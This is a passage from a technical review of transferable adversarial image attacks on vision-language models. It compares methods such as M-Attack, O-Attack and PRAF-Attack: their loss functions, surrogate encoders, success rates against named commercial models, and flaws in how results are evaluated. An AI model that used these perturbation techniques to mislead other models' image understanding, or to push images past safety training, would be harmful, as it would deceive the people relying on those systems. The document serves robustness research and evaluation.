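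Neither part makes up for having too few surrogates. With ViT-B/16 as the only surrogate, FRA-Attack averaged 14% on the same three models, ahead of M-Attack-V2 at 9% and FOA-Attack at 5%.

### Earlier layers and PRAF-Attack

All of these attacks take their features from the end of the encoder. *SGHA-Attack*, from February 2026, also matches several intermediate layers of a single CLIP surrogate and compares them with layers of CLIP's text encoder. PRAF-Attack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, matches intermediate layers of MPCAttack's five surrogates and chooses the layers by their gradients. For each layer, it computes the gradient that would bring the average patch vector closer to the target's. It then compares this gradient with the one for the final embeddings and picks a few layers from among those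 whose gradients align best.

In each chosen layer, PRAF-Attack compares patches in the same position in the two pictures and keeps only the most similar ones. It adds these terms to the usual match between final embeddings:

loss = (1 − cos of final embeddings) + Σ over chosen layers [ a · (1 − cos of CLS tokens) + b · (1 − average cos of kept patches) ]

The weights a and b balance the CLS tokens against the patches. The target starts out coarse and blocky and sharpens in stages, so the attack matches the broad layout before the details.

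Tests that removed one component at a time, on 100 images and five models (two of them open), suggest that the layer selection contributes most. Average success was 81% for the full attack, 63% without the layer selection, 76% without the patch filter and 78% without the gradual sharpening. The last two differences are small for 100 images. Within the intermediate layers, patch vectors seem more useful than the CLS token. Matching only the patches in those layers gave 92% success on four open models, compared with 87% for matching only the CLS tokens.

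### Measuring whether two encoders are alike

O-Attack, from Nie and colleagues, also uses earlier layers, but starts from a measurement of how similar encoders are. Comparing their vectors directly is not possible, because the vectors may differ in length and the same feature may sit in different positions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how two encoders arrange the same set of pictures. Let X and Y hold the vectors from the two encoders, one row per picture, after subtracting the average of each column. Then

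CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and it doesn't change if one encoder's space is rotated or uniformly enlarged.

Four photographs show a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a car indoors and a car outdoors. One encoder records only the subject, so its features X are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Another records both subject and setting, so its features Y are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). YᵀX then has the entries 4 and 0, which makes the numerator 4² + 0² = 16. In the denominator, ‖XᵀX‖ is 4 and ‖YᵀY‖ is √32, or 5.66. The CKA is therefore 16 / (4 × 5.66) = 0.71. If the second encoder recorded only the setting, the CKA would be 0.

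Nie and colleagues applied this to 1,000 captioned photographs and the last five layers of each encoder. The surrogates were two CLIP models, ViT-B/16 and ViT-G/14, and the victims were the encoders of two open VLMs, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. The surrogates and victims were not most alike at their last layers. ViT-G/14 and InternVL-3.5, for example, were more alike at some pairs of slightly earlier layers. Within CLIP, some earlier layers of the image and text encoders also matched each other at least as well as the last ones.

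This is a plausible but limited reason to use earlier layers. Results from two open victims are weak evidence about GPT or Claude, whose encoders outsiders cannot measure. The finding is also only a correlation, because the measurement did not test whether layers with higher CKA transfer better. CKA describes how encoders arrange ordinary photographs, whereas an attack depends on how they respond to small pixel changes, which is closer to the gradient alignment of Demontis and colleagues. Nie and colleagues note that CKA alone does not establish that a victim will behave like the surrogates. O-Attack also selects a run of late layers for their similarity to the surrogate's own last layer, not to a victim.

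### O-Attack's objective

At each step, O-Attack takes several random crops and scores each one on each surrogate. The picture score r is the similarity to the target picture, averaged over the late layers. The text score t measures how much closer the crop is to the target's caption than to the original's. The attack lowers

−mean(r) + λ · variance(r) + α · [ −mean(t) + λ′ · variance(t) ]

where λ, λ′ and α are fixed weights. The variance terms penalise disagreement between surrogates and between crops. If three surrogates give scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.08. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same mean and no variance, so the attack prefers them.

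O-Attack also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and is normally used in training to prevent overfitting. Here it makes each surrogate slightly different every time the attack uses it. The attack draws the amount of dropout from a range that it gradually widens. MBA, the classifier attack, similarly sampled many versions of its surrogate.

The penalty has a theoretical justification. If a victim behaves like a reweighted mixture of the surrogates, its expected score satisfies

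victim's score ≥ μ − √κ · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrogates' scores and κ measures how far the reweighting departs from equal weights. Suppose a victim resembles the second and third surrogates equally and the first not at all. Then κ is 0.5. With scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, σ is 0.28, and the bound is 0.5 − 0.71 × 0.28 = 0.3, exactly the score this victim would give. With equal scores it would be 0.5. The result says nothing about a victim that relies on features none of the surrogates has, and Nie and colleagues state that it does not guarantee success on an unseen model.

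The removal tests cover six commercial models, with M-Attack for comparison:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| M-Attack | 40% |
| Variance penalty only | 60% |
| Variance penalty and text | 61% |
| Variance penalty, late layers and dropout | 64% |
| Variance penalty, text and late layers | 71% |
| Full O-Attack | 81% |

Text on its own adds almost nothing, but removing it from the full attack lowers performance by 17 points. It appears to help only alongside the late layers. Late layers and dropout each add about ten points when the parts they build on are present.

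The increase from 40% to 60% is harder to attribute to the variance penalty, because O-Attack also averages several crops per step and uses Adam-style steps, as M-Attack-V2 does but M-Attack does not. The table has no version with these changes but without the penalty.

The comparison may also mix sample sizes, because the full attack's figures come from 1,000 images, while those for the incomplete versions are whole percentages on every model, which suggests 100 images. Other dropout ranges gave averages of 73% to 76%, also in whole percentages. If the gap to 81% is real, most of the benefit of dropout depends on choosing the right range, and the chosen range may partly be fitted to the six models used to test it.

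### The objective or the surrogates

The four groups that developed these attacks each tested M-Attack and several later methods on 1,000 images, with a judge score of about 0.5 as the threshold. The table gives the average gain over M-Attack in percentage points. Each column is one group's study, with the number of commercial models in brackets.

| Attack | Usual surrogates | O-Attack study (10) | FRA-Attack study (6) | PRAF-Attack study (6) | IAU-FOA study (6) |
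|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 3 CLIP | +8 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 CLIP | +29 | +19 | +17 | +19 |
| MPCAttack | 3 CLIP, DINOv2, InternVL3-1B | +28 | – | +24 | +24 |
| FRA-Attack | 3 CLIP | – | +25 | – | – |
| PRAF-Attack | as MPCAttack | – | – | +32 | – |
| IAU-FOA | as MPCAttack | – | – | – | +40 |
| O-Attack | 3 CLIP | +41 | – | – | – |

The older attacks rank in roughly the same order across studies, so their gains are fairly trustworthy. But each study's top result is for its own attack, and the victim models differ, so the table can't be used to rank the four newest attacks.

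The comparison also mixes the effect of matching more features with the effect of using more surrogates, because some attacks use more surrogates than others. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* tests M-Attack-V2 with several surrogate sets, including MPCAttack's. Adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to M-Attack-V2's own four encoders raised success on GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 83% at the lenient threshold of 0.3. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were already at 95% or more. The share of descriptions with at least half the keywords rose by four points each on GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, and by ten on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

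The PRAF-Attack paper gives a fuller comparison, in which the older attacks also received the two extra encoders. These are the averages over six open models:

| Attack | Usual surrogates | With DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 56% | 68% |
| FOA-Attack | 60% | 73% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 74% | 79% |
| MPCAttack | – | 80% |
| PRAF-Attack | – | 88% |

With its usual surrogates, M-Attack trails MPCAttack by 24 points, and adding the extra encoders closes half of that gap. M-Attack-V2 almost matches MPCAttack when it uses them too, so MPCAttack's advantage over M-Attack-V2 comes mostly from the surrogates, at least on these models. PRAF-Attack uses the same five surrogates as MPCAttack, so its eight-point lead must come from its method.

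Part of the benefit of the extra encoders comes from using a surrogate in the same series as one of the target models. M-Attack gained 23 points on InternVL3-78B, a larger model from the added surrogate's series, and between 7 and 12 on each of the other models. An attacker has no such surrogate for a commercial model, so the extra encoders may help less there.

Jia and colleagues say they also gave nearly all the older attacks the same five surrogates. Their result for M-Attack on InternVL3-78B makes this doubtful, because 44% is close to the 43% in the PRAF-Attack comparison with three CLIP encoders and far below the 66% with five surrogates. IAU-FOA's 16-point lead over MPCAttack is safer evidence for its method, because MPCAttack uses those five surrogates by default.

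O-Attack provides the clearest evidence that matching more of the surrogate's features improves transfer. With the same three encoders as M-Attack, it doubled M-Attack's average success on the six commercial models. With the same four encoders as M-Attack-V2, it reached 82%, compared with 69% for M-Attack-V2. With a single surrogate, it still averaged 60%, compared with 46% for FOA-Attack with three.

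O-Attack's lead over MPCAttack comes partly from its longer computing time. With its full number of crops, O-Attack took about 245 seconds per image, while MPCAttack took about 79. When Nie and colleagues cut the number of crops so that O-Attack took 86 seconds, its average fell to 72% and its lead shrank from 12 points to two.

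## Why reported success rates disagree

The rule for counting a success can change an attack's reported rate as much as the choice of attack does. Li and colleagues scored M-Attack and AnyAttack on 1,000 images at seven judge-score thresholds. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, which introduced PRAF-Attack, later repeated the M-Attack test with other target pictures at the five higher thresholds. These are the success rates on GPT-4o:

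| Threshold | M-Attack, Li and colleagues | M-Attack, PRAF-Attack paper | AnyAttack, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | – | 41.9% |
| 0.4 | 61.4% | – | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 68.1% | 8.2% |
| 0.6 | 39.9% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 38.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 22.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

Only the threshold changes within each column. A quarter of M-Attack's images pass at 0.3 but fail at 0.4. Their scores fall in the range labeled "related but not highly similar" in the judge's instructions. Newer attacks are also sensitive to the threshold. PRAF-Attack, for example, succeeded on 61% of images against GPT-5.4 at a threshold of 0.5 and on 3% at 0.9.

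The threshold also changes the size of M-Attack's lead over AnyAttack. On GPT-4o, M-Attack's success rate is twice AnyAttack's at a threshold of 0.3 and more than seven times as high at 0.5. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack leads by 21.1% to 19.4% at 0.3 and M-Attack leads by 5.5% to 4.6% at 0.5, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

### What the judge's scores mean

Reported success rates can also depend on whether a score of exactly 0.5 counts. Nie and colleagues count only scores above 0.5, while Jia and colleagues also count 0.5. In Li and colleagues' test, the success rates at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 are identical, as are those at 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge evidently gave only a few round scores. M-Attack's rate falls by 21 points between 0.5 and 0.6. If all the images behind that drop scored exactly 0.5, counting them would give a rate of 61%, and excluding them would give 40%.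 The judge's instructions place 0.5 both in the band for descriptions that share a theme and in the band for descriptions of the same subject, so it is unclear what that score means.

The judge is also instructed to ignore small details and accept extra information that does not contradict the other description, so an answer that mixes the two pictures could still earn credit for the subject it shares with the target. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the original shows a motorboat and the target shows sheep in a field. Several models described sheep looking out of a vehicle, and some mentioned the name Yamaha from the boat. In another, with a toy fire engine as the original and geese as the target, Gemini 3.1 described a surreal composite of a duck and a toy-like structure. Nie and colleagues do not give the scores for these answers. A person reading the second answer would probably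 suspect that something was wrong with the picture.

The choice of judge also affects the reported rates. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* uses GPT-6.1 Sol for both the judge score and keyword matching on the newest models. Li and colleagues had used GPT-4o for keyword matching, and the manual check they describe covered only the keyword matches, not the judge scores. The table compares the two measures at their most lenient settings, with 100 images in each test.

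| Attack | GPT-4o, judge score | GPT-4o, keywords | GPT-6 Astra, judge score | GPT-6 Astra, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (ViT-B/32) | 2% | 8% | 2% | 14% |
| SSA-CWA | 9% | 11% | 11% | 23% |
| AnyAttack | 42% | 44% | 28% | 48% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 82% | 40% | 51% |

M-Attack's judge score was higher than its keyword rate on GPT-4o (95% against 82%) but lower on GPT-6 Astra (40% against 51%). The judge score also fell relative to the keyword rate for AnyAttack and SSA-CWA. A more resistant victim model should lower both measures, so a stricter judge, more generous keyword matching, or both probably explain part of the shift. Some of M-Attack's decline is likely to be real, since its keyword rate also fell, but the drop in its judge score does not measure how much more resistant GPT-6 Astra is than GPT-4o.

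### AnyAttack from 42% to 2.3%

AnyAttack's reported success rate is 42% on GPT-4o, 28% on GPT-6 Astra and 2.3% on GPT-5.4. Listing M-Attack's rate from the same tests helps separate the possible causes of the differences.

| Test | Victim | Images | Threshold | AnyAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.3 | 42% | 87% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.5 | 8.2% | 61% |
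| PRAF-Attack paper | GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 68% |
| M-Attack-V2 paper | GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 0.3 | 28% | 40% |
| PRAF-Attack paper | GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.0% | 23% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 22% |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 29% |

The fall from 42% to 2.3% is a factor of 18. On GPT-4o, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 accounts for a factor of five. That leaves a factor of about 3.6 for the different victim model, the different target images and the different group running the attack.

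The rest of the gap can be explained without the change of victim model. The PRAF-Attack paper reports a 0.9% success rate for AnyAttack on GPT-4o itself, about a ninth of Li and colleagues' figure at the same threshold. Its targets came from MSCOCO, but M-Attack did slightly better in that test than in Li and colleagues', so the targets can't have been much harder in general, nor the judge much stricter. The most likely cause is how the researchers ran AnyAttack.

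AnyAttack is much weaker without the two encoders that its fine-tuning stage adds. The PRAF-Attack paper lists only "pre-training" as AnyAttack's surrogate, so the researchers may have skipped the fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues list all three encoders and obtained 2.3% on GPT-5.4, the highest of the three rates on that model. That is still well below 8.2%, so GPT-5.4 may also be harder for AnyAttack to fool, as it is for M-Attack.

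The 28% success rate on GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence that it is more resistant than GPT-4o. The rate is lower by 14 images per 100, which is barely more than chance would produce, and the judge had also changed. AnyAttack did about as well on both models by the keyword measure.

### SSA-CWA with and without a target

SSA-CWA had a success rate of 22% on Bard, but only 9% on GPT-4o and 4% on Gemini 2.0 in Li and colleagues' test, which defined success differently. The Bard test was untargeted, so any wrong description counted as a success, such as mistaking a panda's face for a woman's. In Li and colleagues' test, that answer would count only if it resembled the description of the target.

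Li and colleagues kept SSA-CWA's original surrogates but tested it as a targeted attack, so an answer that the attack made worse didn't count as a success unless it matched the target. Among SSA-CWA's failures, 21% of the answers from GPT-4o, 29% from Claude 3.5 and 75% from Gemini 2.0 were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Some of these answers may have named the wrong main object, which would have counted as a success under the 2023 rule.

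The M-Attack-V2 paper notes that SSA-CWA's code reads files in alphabetical order, so a file named 10 comes before one named 2. Anyone who pairs the outputs with targets in numerical order compares most images with the wrong target and can record real successes as failures. With each image matched to its own target, SSA-CWA scored 11% on GPT-6 Astra, 12% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. SSA-CWA stayed between 8% and 12% on GPT-6 Astra at all four step sizes the researchers tried, so a poor step size doesn't explain the low rates.

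Liu and colleagues reported an 86% success rate for a targeted SSA-CWA attack on GPT-4o, but they used a larger ensemble, simpler targets and a looser rule for counting success. No published test changes these conditions one at a time. The low rates come only from the group behind M-Attack, since the three other studies in the table above leave out SSA-CWA. Those rates show that SSA-CWA with its 2023 surrogates is a weak targeted attack, but they are little evidence of how it performs with a larger ensemble.

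### Samples, repeated runs and changing models

A success rate measured on 100 images can be misleading even when the attack, victim model and threshold stay the same. M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on 100 images to 87% on 1,000 against GPT-4o, and from 29% to 19% against Claude 3.5. For the 100-image test on Claude, Li and colleagues had also chosen a step size that worked well on that model. With their usual step size, the rate was 26%. Choosing a setting by its results on the test images tends to inflate the reported rate.

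Success rates also vary when a test on 100 images is repeated. The M-Attack-V2 paper reports three success rates for its attack on GPT-6 Luna with nominally the same settings: 76% in the main comparison, 72% in the step-size test and 58% in the ablation tests. This 18-point spread is larger than the 12-point drop from removing momentum on the same model. The paper used default sampling for newer models such as GPT-6 Luna, so a model can describe the same picture differently each time. Results within one batch of tests may still be comparable, but small differences between batches mean little.

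Companies also update their models, sometimes without changing the name. Nie and colleagues note that repeating an evaluation requires the image pairs, captions, random seeds, model version, settings and raw answers. The name in a results table can be too vague to identify the version; their "Gemini 3.1", for example, is a preview of the smaller Flash-Lite model. Without the original answers, a later researcher cannot tell whether a different rate comes from the model or from the test.

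### Pairs that already resemble each other

If the original and target images both show a dog, a correct description of the original can be counted as a successful attack. Scoring the unaltered originals against the targets would check for this directly. Failed attacks provide a rough substitute, because the model usually still describes the original image.

The PRAF-Attack paper reports a 0.0% success rate on six commercial models for Chain of Attack, an older method with a single surrogate. Almost none of the paper's 1,000 pairs can therefore have been similar enough to pass the 0.5 threshold without a working attack. In the M-Attack-V2 paper, AttackVLM passes the 0.3 threshold on at most 3% of the 100 pairs, so chance resemblance adds little to the judge-based rates there either.

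Failed attacks score higher on the most lenient keyword measure. With AttackVLM, the models' descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 13% to 17% of the images, even though the attack almost always failed by the judge score. SSA-CWA's 23% on GPT-6 Astra is therefore only about nine points above a failed attack's score. Shared subjects probably explain some of these matches, and generous matching of near-synonyms may explain the rest.

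### Rival attacks as baselines

Researchers usually run their competitors' attacks themselves, and the results can depend heavily on how they do it. For example, AdvDiffVLM's success rate on GPT-4o is 2% in Li and colleagues' test at a threshold of 0.3 but 29% in the PRAF-Attack paper at 0.5. The higher rate came with the stricter threshold, which can only lower a rate, so the difference must come from the images, the victim model's version or the judge. AdvDiffVLM also has no fixed pixel limit, so whoever runs it has more freedom over the attack's strength.

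The two tests even rank the older attacks in opposite order. AnyAttack has a higher success rate than AdvDiffVLM in Li and colleagues' comparison (42% versus 2%) but a lower one in the PRAF-Attack paper (0.9% versus 29%).

Missing materials cause similar problems. The public release of SGHA-Attack does not include the generated images that guide the attack, so the M-Attack-V2 paper used the target image instead, a fallback that the official code provides. SGHA-Attack then succeeded on at most 3% of images against the three models in the main comparison. This may underestimate how well the attack works with the generated images.

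### Which comparisons survive

Three studies tested M-Attack, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack on the same three model names, each with 1,000 image pairs and a threshold of 0.5:

| Victim | Attack | PRAF-Attack paper | Jia and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | M-Attack | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | M-Attack-V2 | 37% | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | MPCAttack | 38% | 39% | 44% |
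| Claude 4.6 | M-Attack | 44% | 43% | 43% |
| Claude 4.6 | M-Attack-V2 | 65% | 63% | 76% |
| Claude 4.6 | MPCAttack | 67% | 62% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 | M-Attack | 28% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 | M-Attack-V2 | 44% | 51% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 | MPCAttack | 63% | 68% | 78% |

Reported success rates for the same attack on the same model differ by as much as 23 points, so they depend on more than the attack itself. The first two studies agree closely, but they share an author, so their results are not fully independent. However, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack beat M-Attack on every model in every study, by margins far too large to be due to chance.

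MPCAttack's lead over M-Attack-V2 holds only on Gemini 3.1. On GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, the two are within about three points of each other. The M-Attack-V2 paper reports a 61% success rate for its own attack on GPT-6.1 Sol and 38% for MPCAttack, but no other group has compared the two on that model.

M-Attack's advantage over AnyAttack on GPT and Gemini models holds at every threshold and in every rerun. The evidence doesn't show which attack is stronger on Claude 3.5, but on Claude 4.6, M-Attack's success rate is above 40% and AnyAttack's is below 2% in all three studies. It is still unclear whether AnyAttack or AdvDiffVLM is stronger. Settling that would require a test in which each attack's creators supply the images.

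## How success varies across families of vision-language models

Success depends heavily on the victim model, even when the attack, the images and the scoring rule stay the same. In a September 2026 test by Nie and colleagues, M-Attack succeeded on 74% of images against the open model LLaVA 1.6, 29% against GPT-5.4 and 13% against ByteDance's Seed 2.0. They ran 1,000 image pairs against each of 24 VLMs and counted an attack as successful if its judge score was above 0.5. The table shows about half of the models.

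| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 74% | 90% | 96% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 61% | 84% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 58% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 56% | 79% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| Claude 4.6 | 43% | 76% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38% | 67% | 81% |
| Grok (xAI) | 38% | 80% | 86% |
| Mistral 3.5 | 35% | 49% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 47% | 77% |
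| Gemma 3 (Google) | 27% | 48% | 71% |
| Step 3.7 (StepFun) | 17% | 46% | 71% |
| Seed 2.0 (ByteDance) | 13% | 16% | 49% |

The models fall in much the same order of success rate under different attacks. Across all 24 models, the rank correlation between M-Attack's success rates and O-Attack's is 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. Both attacks use the same three CLIP encoders, so the order may partly reflect how much each model resembles those encoders. Success rates vary less across models under O-Attack, the stronger attack. Its best rate is about twice its worst, while M-Attack's best is almost six times its worst. M-Attack-V2 gained at least 14 points over M-Attack on every model except Seed 2.0, where it gained three.

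Several names in the table refer to small, cheap versions of the models. Seed, Step and Nova are Lite or Flash versions, and "Claude 4.6" is Sonnet, not the larger Opus. The Grok model appears as 4.3 in the results but as 4.1 Fast in the list of models. The table therefore doesn't show how the companies' best models rank.

### Open and commercial models

Two other groups tested many models with the same threshold and number of images. Yuan and colleagues list 15 VLMs, three of which are other models on the list with reasoning switched on. Jia and colleagues tested six open and six commercial models for their October 2026 study. In August, they had tried three of the attacks on five newer commercial models.

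M-Attack's success rate averaged 35% over six commercial models in both studies, although the models were mostly different. On the open models, it averaged 45% in the first study and 59% in the second. Nie and colleagues found a similar gap, with averages of 55% on the seven open models they ran on their own computers and 37% on the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models.

The order of the main commercial families in 2026 is also the same in all three studies. M-Attack succeeded on 22% to 29% of images against GPT models, 27% to 43% against Gemini models and 42% to 54% against Claude models.

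The order is similar when models are compared on question-answering accuracy, which doesn't rely on a judge's score. Nie and colleagues attacked 300 pictures from VQA v2, a public set of questions about photographs, and measured how often six models still answered correctly. Under M-Attack, Gemini 3.1 kept 63% of its original accuracy, GPT-5.4 kept 52%, Grok 50%, Qwen 3.5 47%, Kimi K2.5 39% and Claude 4.6 36%. Because accuracy on unaltered pictures ranged from 45% to 79%, the share kept is a fairer comparison than the final accuracy.

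Yuan and colleagues report a 19% success rate for M-Attack on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the lowest among their open models, but this figure is doubtful. Four older attacks, which succeeded on at most 2% of images against every other model in the panel, scored 9% to 16% on this one. The judge therefore seems to have counted as successes some answers that had little to do with the attack, and M-Attack's real effect may be smaller than 19%. Nie and colleagues' 27% for M-Attack on the 12-billion-parameter version is the better estimate of Gemma 3's resistance, because their results do not have this problem. AnyAttack scored only 0.3% there.

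### The order changes with the budget

All the rates so far allow changes of up to 16 per pixel value. Nie and colleagues also tried smaller budgets on six models. These are M-Attack's success rates on four of them:

| Victim | Budget of 8 | Budget of 12 | Budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 28% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 21% | 30% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 | 4% | 38% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 18% | 50% |

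GPT-5.4 is the most resistant of the four models at a budget of 16, but Claude and Kimi are far more resistant than GPT-5.4 at a budget of 8. The rates at the smaller budgets are whole percentages, which suggests they were measured on 100 images, but a difference between 16% and 2% is still unlikely to be chance. O-Attack shows the same pattern at a budget of 8, with success rates of 52% on GPT-5.4, 40% on Claude 4.6 and 25% on Kimi K2.5.

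Claude 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 seem unaffected by faint patterns but respond sharply to stronger ones, while GPT-5.4 responds more gradually. Because of this difference, which nobody has explained, a claim about which family is most resistant holds only for a particular perturbation budget.

Some recent models have little resistance even to faint changes. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against Grok 4.7 at a budget of 8, using the lenient threshold of 0.3. It reached 44% to 51% on three GPT-6 models. With a budget of 4, no attack exceeded 20% on the GPT-6 models.

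### Claude and GPT changed places

In 2025, GPT models were the easiest of the three main commercial families to fool and Claude models were by far the hardest, but by 2026 the order had reversed. The table shows M-Attack's results on successive generations of these models. The first three rows come from the group that developed M-Attack and use 100 images each, while the other rows use 1,000.

| Threshold | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
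|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | GPT-4o: 95% | Claude 3.5: 29% | Gemini 2.0: 78% |
| 0.3 | GPT-5: 98% | Claude 4.0: 8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 83% |
| 0.3 | GPT-6 Astra: 40% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 85% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 87% |
| 0.5 | GPT-4o: 61% | Claude 3.5: 6% | – |
| 0.5 | GPT-5.2: 24% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 42% | Gemini 3 Flash: 27% |
| 0.5 | GPT-5.5: 29% | Claude Opus 4.8: 54% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 31% |

The change of judge for the newest models cannot explain the reversal, because a stricter judge would lower every family's rate, and Claude's rose. The reversal also appears at the higher threshold in tests by Yuan et al. and Jia et al., who both used GPT-4o as the judge. These groups also did not run M-Attack badly, because the test that gave a 29% success rate on GPT-5.5 gave 68% on LLaVA 1.6.

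M-Attack's success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 to 37% on Claude 3.7, fell to 8% on Claude 4.0, then rose to 42% on Sonnet 4.6. The Sonnet 4.6 figure uses the stricter 0.5 threshold, so the rise since Claude 4.0 is at least 34 points. The rate on GPT models seems to have fallen between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but the size of that drop is less certain because no published test of M-Attack on GPT-5 uses the 0.5 threshold.

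Other attacks also succeeded more often on GPT than on Claude among earlier models, and more often on Claude among later ones. At a threshold of 0.3, FOA-Attack succeeded on 94% of images against GPT-5 and 13% against Claude 4.0. At a threshold of 0.5, Yuan and colleagues measured success rates for FOA-Attack of 27% to 31% on two later GPT models and 49% to 51% on two Claude 4.6 models.

GPT models became even harder to fool during 2026, at least with M-Attack-V2. Jia and colleagues measured success rates of 38% on GPT-5.4 and 45% on GPT-5.5, but only 25% to 32% on the three versions of GPT-5.6. The attack succeeded 67% of the time on Claude Opus 5, close to the 72% on Opus 4.8, and 55% of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash, slightly more than on earlier Gemini models.

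OpenAI's recent models are still vulnerable. O-Attack succeeded on 77% of images against GPT-5.4, while M-Attack succeeded on 29% using the same three encoders. If OpenAI had trained the model to resist small pixel changes in general, O-Attack should also have done badly. A likelier explanation is that GPT-5.4's way of processing images differs more than its predecessors' did from the one M-Attack exploits. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the designs of their image encoders, so any account of the reversal is conjecture.

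### Likeness to CLIP

Success rates probably differ between victims because perturbations transfer best to models whose encoders resemble the surrogates. LLaVA 1.6 has a CLIP encoder, and M-Attack fools it more often than any other model in either Nie and colleagues' panel or Jia and colleagues' main panel.

Experiments on bare encoders, where the researchers know exactly what the victim is, support this. The M-Attack-V2 paper tested ten public encoders. On the middle-sized DINOv2 encoder, images made by attacking the small and large DINOv2 encoders reached cosine similarities of 0.45 and 0.32 with their targets, while images made by attacking the two CLIP encoders with the same patch size reached only 0.13 and 0.24. The type of training therefore matters even when the patch size is the same.

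Across whole VLMs the relationship is much weaker. M-Attack succeeded on 58% of images against Qwen3-VL, whose encoder started from SigLIP 2, but on 27% against Gemma 3, which also uses an encoder from the SigLIP family. InternVL 3.5 has its own encoder, yet the attack succeeded on 61% of images against it, not far below the rate for LLaVA.

The size of the language model seems to matter little. Jia and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded on 57% of images against both the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which share an encoder design. Against InternVL3, the rate fell from about 65% on the 14-billion-parameter version to 44% on the 78-billion-parameter version, which has a much larger image encoder. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the change in encoder caused the drop, although the two InternVL3 models may also differ in their training.

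MPCAttack, which adds DINOv2 and a small InternVL encoder to the usual surrogates, has a clear advantage over M-Attack-V2 on Gemini models but not on GPT, Claude or Grok models. Jia and colleagues found that it beat M-Attack-V2 by 15 to 17 points on each of the three Gemini models they tested, while the two attacks were never more than 1.5 points apart on their eight GPT and Claude models. On Grok, Nie and colleagues found M-Attack-V2 ahead by 13 points.

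Gemini's encoder may have more in common with DINOv2 or InternVL than other companies' encoders do. When the M-Attack-V2 researchers added those two encoders to their attack, the keyword measure also improved most on a Gemini model. But MPCAttack has a different objective as well, and Jia and colleagues state that they gave M-Attack-V2 the same surrogates as MPCAttack. If they did, MPCAttack's lead on Gemini must come from its objective.

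Similarity between encoders may also help explain why most attacks target the encoder rather than the VLM's output text. Attacks on the output text had worked less well on Bard, and *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) reports similar difficulty in transferring images meant to override a model's safety training. An attack on the output text is optimized through a particular connector and language model, so the perturbation can depend on details of those components that other VLMs do not share.

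### Patch size

Li and colleagues removed M-Attack's three surrogates one at a time. Without ViT-B/32, the only one with a patch size of 32, success on Claude 3.5 fell from 26% to 3%. Similarly, in the surrogate tests for M-Attack-V2, only a pair of encoders with a patch size of 32 worked well on Claude 3.7. Five other sets of four surrogates, all containing that pair, had success rates of 59% to 73% on Claude 3.7, so the other two surrogates in the set hardly mattered.

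The tests on bare encoders suggest why. Four of the ten encoders are CLIP models of the same overall size, two from OpenAI and two trained on LAION images. Each pair has one encoder with a patch size of 16 and one with a patch size of 32. The table uses similarities from the M-Attack-V2 paper to compare a surrogate that shares the victim's training source with one that shares its patch size.

| Victim encoder | Surrogate with same source, other patch size | Surrogate with other source, same patch size |
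|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, patch size 32 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| LAION, patch size 32 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI, patch size 16 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
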